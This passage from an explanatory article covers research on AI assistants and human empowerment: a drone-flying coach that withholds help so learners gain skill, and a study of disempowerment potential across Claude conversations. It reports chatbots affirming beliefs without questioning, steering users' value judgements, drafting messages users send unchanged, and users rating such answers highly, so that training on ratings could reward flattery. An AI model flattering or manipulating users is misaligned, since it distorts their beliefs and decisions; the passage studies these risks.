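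where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward for flying well $k$ steps later. They call this the *value of independence*. In the driver's case, an ordinary assistant would get credit for every left turn it prompted her to make. A coach would get credit only if she became better at turning without prompts. If her unaided success rate at the junction rose from 25% to 50%, for example, her expected time from there would fall by 3.5 minutes.

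This quantity takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained the coach to raise the skill of simulated learners. They assumed that beginners gain most from success, while more skilled learners gain more from failure. The training therefore rewards the coach for letting learners fail when they can learn from it. With real people, the coach estimates skill from how quickly they reach each gate on the course, and gives beginners more help.

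Thirty-three people trained for about 40 minutes, with 11 assigned to each of three coaches. The table compares their test laps before and after training.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on skill improvement | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Reduces help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Makes the smallest correction needed | 6.2% | 1.1 |

Learners with the first coach improved significantly on both measures, but the direct comparisons between coaches were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16). The study also had no group that practised without a coach, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice alone. Participants took the final test straight after training, and software controlled the drone's thrust and pitch throughout. The results are promising, but they need to be confirmed in a larger study that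 also tests whether the skill lasts.

Wang and colleagues call the arrangement non-cooperative because a learner would accept more help to drive a faster lap, but the coach withholds it. In an assistance game, both players share one reward. The coach resembles the diagnostic AI that works around the doctor, except that the coach's learners have chosen to be taught. A driver who just wants to reach the clinic on time has not made that choice, and an app that let her struggle at the junction to build her skills would override her goal. If she does want to learn, her own reward includes driving well later, so the app can teach her without conflicting with it.

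### Influence in real conversations

An assistant can also affect what people believe and value, which is harder to test than skill. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This differs from low empowerment in the technical sense, since someone with a lot of influence may still act on a false belief. Losing a skill isn't disempowerment under this definition unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or live by their values.

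A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each effect as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user's regret at sending a message the AI wrote.

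The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrates the three effects with the example of a user who asks whether their partner is manipulative. It also reports Anthropic's figures for severe potential, which the table combines with the rates at which the researchers found signs of actual harm.

| Effect | Example | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI says yes without asking any questions | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
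| Distorted value judgements | The AI tells the user to put self-protection before communication | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The AI writes a confrontational message, which the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one effect, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

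The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can still mean confusing moderate with severe. The data probably undercount actual harm, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. Users gave lower ratings when the transcript showed that they had acted against their values, often with regret.

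An AI trained directly on such ratings could learn to flatter people and make their decisions for them. The researchers tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the answers available. The scoring model therefore neither favored disempowering answers, as users seemed to, nor penalized them.

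None of this shows how much Claude changed people. Someone who already believes their neighbours are spying on them may look for a chatbot that agrees, and might have become just as convinced without one. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparable figure for how often that happens. It examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone's beliefs from week to week.

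The ratings have similar limits, because users choose which conversations to rate and judge each one as a whole, without seeing how another answer would have read. They may approve of being told what to do, or be grateful for help with a serious problem. Among rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. New models had come out shortly before, but the mix of users may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

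### Training on long-term outcomes

Developers could respond by training assistants on what happens to people later. *Who's in Charge?* recommends research on this. The exercise and drone experiments are early versions of it, although they measured outcomes within a single session. To train on outcomes over months, developers would have to follow the same people across many conversations, including people who stop using the assistant. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, which is why the researchers used rated conversations to study trends. Keeping ordinary conversations longer would put users' privacy at greater risk.

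Developers would also have to assign different kinds of help at random. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an assistant had made people more dependent or had attracted people who were already struggling. To measure skills, they would need to test people occasionally without the assistant, as the Othello study did.

Such trials would have to be large. The 0.25-disc difference in later Othello scores was about 0.08 standard deviations. A standard rule of thumb is to divide 16 by the square of that number, which gives about 2,500 people in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect that size. The trial would still show only which assistant had better results overall. Training an assistant also requires knowing which of its many replies helped, and any one reply is only very weakly linked to an outcome months later.

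Developers can agree on what a good outcome is for a skill, because the driver either makes the turn alone or doesn't. They can also check some beliefs against the facts. They have no such test for values, because people may judge a change differently before and after it, as Bob did with the conspiracy theories.
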